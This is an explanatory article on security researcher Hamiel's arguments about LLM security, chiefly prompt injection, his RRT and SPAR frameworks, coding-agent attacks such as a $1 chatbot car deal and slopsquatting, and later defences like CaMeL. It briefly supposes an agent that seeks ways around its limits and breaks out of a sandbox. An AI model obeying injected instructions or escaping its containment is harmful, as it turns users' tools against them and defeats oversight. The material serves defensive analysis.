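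His post went through the popular claims one at a time. He didn't think ChatGPT let attackers do things beyond their skill, because it made confident mistakes that only an experienced person would notice. Researchers had used it to write malware, but only after a lot of trial and error, and usually in Python, which malware authors seldom use. A criminal who wanted a convincing phishing email would do better with a copy of a real company email and a translation tool. Hamiel called ChatGPT's ability to find flaws in code "incredibly hit or miss". He also suspected that GPT-4 had memorised some of the test questions it did well on, and doubted that making models bigger would fix their problems.

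Hamiel worried that companies would connect LLMs to their products. OpenAI had just announced plugins, which would let ChatGPT take actions such as ordering groceries. He described an LLM as "a single interface with an unlimited number of undocumented protocols". A tester can work through the limited set of commands an ordinary program accepts, but an LLM accepts anything a person can phrase, so developers can't list all the ways it might fail before release. They may also be unable to fix the failures if the model belongs to another company. Hamiel predicted that attackers would plant instructions in log files for AI security tools to read. He also expected chat features to be switched on by default, so that companies would send private documents to outsiders without having decided to.

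In May 2023 he followed this with advice for developers on prompt injection, and later that year he discussed the subject on a Security Weekly podcast, *AI Attacks and LLM Security Matters* (2023).

His personal blog, Perilous Tech, has a wider subject. On the social network Mastodon, Hamiel writes that he thinks about technology's effect on humanity and the dangers of an "overabundance of tech overoptimism", and that he publishes "occasional thoughts" on the blog. It was running by August 2025, when it appeared in his byline on an essay he wrote with Gary Marcus. He doesn't say in either place when or why he started it, though his dislike of overoptimism is a likely motive.

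Hamiel's posts for Kudelski are more practical, with advice for companies and developers. In the March 2023 post, he refers readers to a Kudelski white paper on AI coding assistants. The posts are not especially corporate in tone, and in the May post he blames "AI Hustle Bros" for promoting automated systems whose failures have no consequences for them.

### Why he thinks prompt injection cannot be fully fixed

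In the May post, the toy program checks three texts for the word "attack". It should return False, True, True, but an instruction injected into the third text changes the last result to False. If a company used such a program to screen messages, an attacker could get a message through by adding a sentence to it.

Hamiel explained the cause by showing what an application sends to an LLM. OpenAI's programming interface for chat did not remember conversations at the time, so the developer's program had to send everything again with each new question. In his example, a user asks what Ford's first production vehicle was, and the LLM answers that it was the Model A of 1903. The user then asks, "How many were sold?" For that question to make sense, the program has to send four things together:

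1. the developer's instruction, which tells the LLM to be a helpful bot that answers questions
2. the user's first question
3. the LLM's first answer
4. the user's second question

(The LLM then gave the sales of the Model T, a different car, which Hamiel left for readers to spot.)

A label identifies each item as coming from the developer, the user or the LLM. Hamiel found that prompt injection worked despite the labels. The LLM has to process all of the text at once, and nothing forces it to treat one part as commands and another as data.

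Many people had proposed fixes that added more text. A course co-taught by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, recommended putting special punctuation marks around the user's input to mark where it began and ended for the LLM. Hamiel called such methods "basically begging your application not to do something".

He argued that no defence can stop every prompt injection, which would be true even if one stopped nearly all of them. He thought the remainder mattered because an attacker with a good enough reason will keep trying, and needs to succeed only once. He limited the claim to LLMs built on the transformer, the design nearly all of them used, and to what was possible "today".

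### Refrain, Restrict, Trap

Since he didn't expect a cure, Hamiel proposed a method for limiting the damage. He called it RRT, for Refrain, Restrict, Trap.

Refraining means leaving the LLM out. Hamiel tells developers to ask what the consequences of a failure or manipulation would be, what the LLM would add that the application couldn't do before, and what it would do better than other methods. If they still want one, they should divide the work into steps and use the LLM only where it is needed. Ordinary code is better at jobs like reformatting data, because it is faster and gives the same result every time. Ordinary code would also suit his toy program, although he doesn't make this point himself. A simple text search would have found "attack" in the third text regardless of what else was there.

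The second step, Restrict, covers three things:

- **What the LLM can affect.** An injected command that deletes one person's email is bad, but one that deletes the whole company's is far worse. The application should therefore work for one user at a time where possible and have few permissions, and a person should approve any dangerous command. One application's LLM should not be able to reach another's data, the lesson of his MySpace talk.
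- **What the LLM reads.** Developers should keep out untrusted text where they can. Besides web pages, it can come from log files, other applications and the users themselves. It is hard to filter because an injection is written in ordinary language, without the special characters that many older attacks rely on.
- **What the LLM does unsupervised.** Hamiel advised against systems that can start further AI agents and act without a person's involvement.

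The last step, Trap, puts conventional checks around the LLM. A developer can remove certain text from the input, limit its length, or inspect the output before passing it on. Hamiel suggested starting with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for such checks, but he had the least confidence in this step. He wrote that developers have always tried to solve security problems by filtering, which is "incredibly hard to get right" even in predictable software. Strict filters also annoy users.

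Hamiel acknowledged that the method doesn't stop an LLM from producing misinformation or stop users from persuading it to break its maker's rules. Only refraining from using LLMs eliminates the risk of prompt injection, and he accepted that some products couldn't follow every step. An email assistant, for instance, has to read messages from strangers. Its developer can still prevent it from sending or deleting anything without approval, so Restrict probably provides most of the protection in products like this.

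Little in RRT is new, since limiting permissions, separating applications and checking inputs were standard advice long before LLMs. Hamiel twice called his points lessons that the industry should have learned long ago. This fits his later claim that most AI security is application security. Relying on established practices also makes the advice easy to adopt, because developers can follow it without waiting for a better model.

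### What makes an AI product safe to use

RRT is for people who build products, while Hamiel's other framework, SPAR, is more useful to people deciding whether to use one. SPAR stands for security, privacy, alignment and reliability, and Hamiel told The AI Summit that a product missing any of the four is not safe to use. He had created the framework by July 2025, when the interviewer asked him about it.

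He defined each property in a sentence, and other parts of the interview help explain them. Security means attackers can't use the product's AI features to access data without authorisation or manipulate a company's decisions. Privacy depends partly on the vendor, which may log what customers type, store it in unexpected places or train its models on it. Reliability means the product does its job consistently.

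Hamiel asks whether the product is "aligned to your best interests", meaning the user's. AI researchers generally use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, or goals that are good for people in general. A shopping assistant that recommends whatever earns its maker the highest commission may be doing what its developers intended, but it would fail Hamiel's test.

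SPAR has no thresholds. Taken literally, its security requirement would rule out almost every LLM product that reads text from strangers, because Hamiel thinks nobody can fully protect such a product from prompt injection. SPAR works better as a list of questions for a buyer, who might otherwise ask only whether the product is accurate.

### Gary Marcus and the case against coding agents

Marcus, the cognitive scientist, has been writing about the flaws of neural networks since 1992. In October 2024 he compared the security of LLMs to Swiss cheese. He got to know Hamiel at Black Hat in August 2025. The two held a 40-minute "fireside chat" there on 6 August, according to the conference schedule on Kudelski Security's website.

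The chat was about hype and its effect on thinking. The session's abstract, *Cybersecurity, AI, and Our Brains* (Black Hat, 2025), argues that "for the time being" a security professional's most valuable resource is the brain. It warns against treating generative AI as a magic wand and against too much cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do one's thinking. Hamiel still saw reason to use AI, and two weeks earlier he had advised newcomers to the field to "use the tools", because finding out what a tool does badly often reveals a security flaw.

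The essay that he and Marcus published later that month was more severe. The Nvidia talk on attacking coding agents had alarmed Marcus, and Hamiel helped him work out what it meant. Marcus writes as "I" only in the opening paragraph. After that they write as "we" and use their first names for what only one of them thought or did. Marcus, for example, was terrified that the number of possible attacks was "basically infinite".

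Marcus and Hamiel begin with a harmless case. A software developer told a car dealership's chatbot to agree with everything a customer said, then got it to offer him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. That chatbot could only reply with text, but a coding agent can install software and run commands, often with a developer's permissions, and it reads public material that anyone can write. Attackers had already found that LLMs sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In what is known as slopsquatting, they published malicious packages under the invented names and waited for developers to install them.

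Marcus and Hamiel agree that an agent should ask before it acts, but they don't expect this defence to be enough. A developer in a hurry may approve a long series of changes without reading them, the way most people accept terms of service. This is also a problem for RRT, which relies on a human to stop the most dangerous commands.

Marcus and Hamiel write that the "best defense would be not using agentic coding altogether." They doubt that many developers will abstain, since the agents save "massive amounts of time", but they think the case for doing so is strong enough to consider. For everyone else, they recommend giving the agents less autonomy, more guardrails and access to fewer files. They compare these precautions to locking the doors and putting the lights on timers in an expensive part of Paris, which may not keep out a determined thief.

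The essay ends with advice from Hamiel's talk, which is to treat coding agents as "lazy, intoxicated robots" rather than as superintelligent systems. The phrase is a joke, but it implies practical precautions, such as checking the agents' work and limiting their access.

### How his arguments look in late 2026

Of Hamiel's views, his low opinion of what LLMs could do for attackers has aged worst. He qualified it with "as of today", and in 2023 he was largely describing a chatbot that could only produce text. But he also argued that if the tools were going to supercharge attackers, they would already have done so, which was a poor guide to the next three years. By July 2026, Rescorla (2026) was warning in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models could "mount sophisticated cyber attacks".

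His case on reliability is weaker too. In 2023 he thought LLMs were too unpredictable for important automated work. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a company that refrains from using them gives up much more than it would have then. Refraining still makes sense where a mistake would be very serious, and in the 2025 essay he restates that step of RRT as applying to high-risk or safety-critical uses. The suggestion that developers avoid coding agents altogether is much harder to defend.

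Finishing a task is only part of software development, though. In November 2026 Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", posted a quote on his weblog from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg was commenting on AI agents that had rewritten curl in the Rust language. In a little over three weeks they turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000. During that time the curl project fixed about 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Stenberg asked whether the copies would keep up. He has an obvious interest in the original, and agents could presumably copy the fixes. But his question is close to Hamiel's complaint in 2023 that people who think you can "prompt your way to success" don't have to maintain the result.

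The security argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on agents performing poorly. A more capable agent does more damage when it follows an attacker's instruction. Rescorla wrote in the same July 2026 draft that attackers can construct input that makes AI systems produce the results the attackers want. Prompt injection still worked three years after Hamiel's post, when Novee used a single GitHub issue to begin its 2026 attack on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

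People have also built many of the systems he advised against. Krebs on Security (2026) described Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that an agent built at a developer's request. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. Any agent that reads such a site takes in text from strangers. The article also covered the compromise of Cline, a coding tool, which gave Cline's authority over a developer's machine to a second agent that the developer had never approved.

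RRT also leaves a gap, because Hamiel designed it for an LLM that an outsider manipulates, not for an agent that looks for a way around its limits on its own. A developer who plans for a careless agent might give it a sandbox that stops accidents and simple injections but may not hold an agent that is good at breaking into computers. "Lazy, intoxicated robot" would be a poor description of such an agent, and a company that took the phrase literally might build its defences too weak.

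Researchers have meanwhile developed stricter ways to limit prompt injection through design. One is CaMeL, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague a document mentioned in some meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

1. One LLM sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads the notes, so text in them can't change the plan.
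2. A second LLM reads the notes and picks out the document's name and the colleague's address. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can't make it act.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the document, it checks whether the rules allow that document to go to that address.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. An attacker can still plant false information in the notes and make a summary of them wrong. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules.

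CaMeL doesn't refute Hamiel's argument, since an LLM that reads an injected instruction can still follow it. Ordinary software around the models separates instructions from data. This is close to his 2023 advice to divide an application into steps and give the LLM as little power as possible, but CaMeL turns that advice into rules that a program can enforce. It also sacrifices much less functionality than refraining does, since the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by only seven percentage points.
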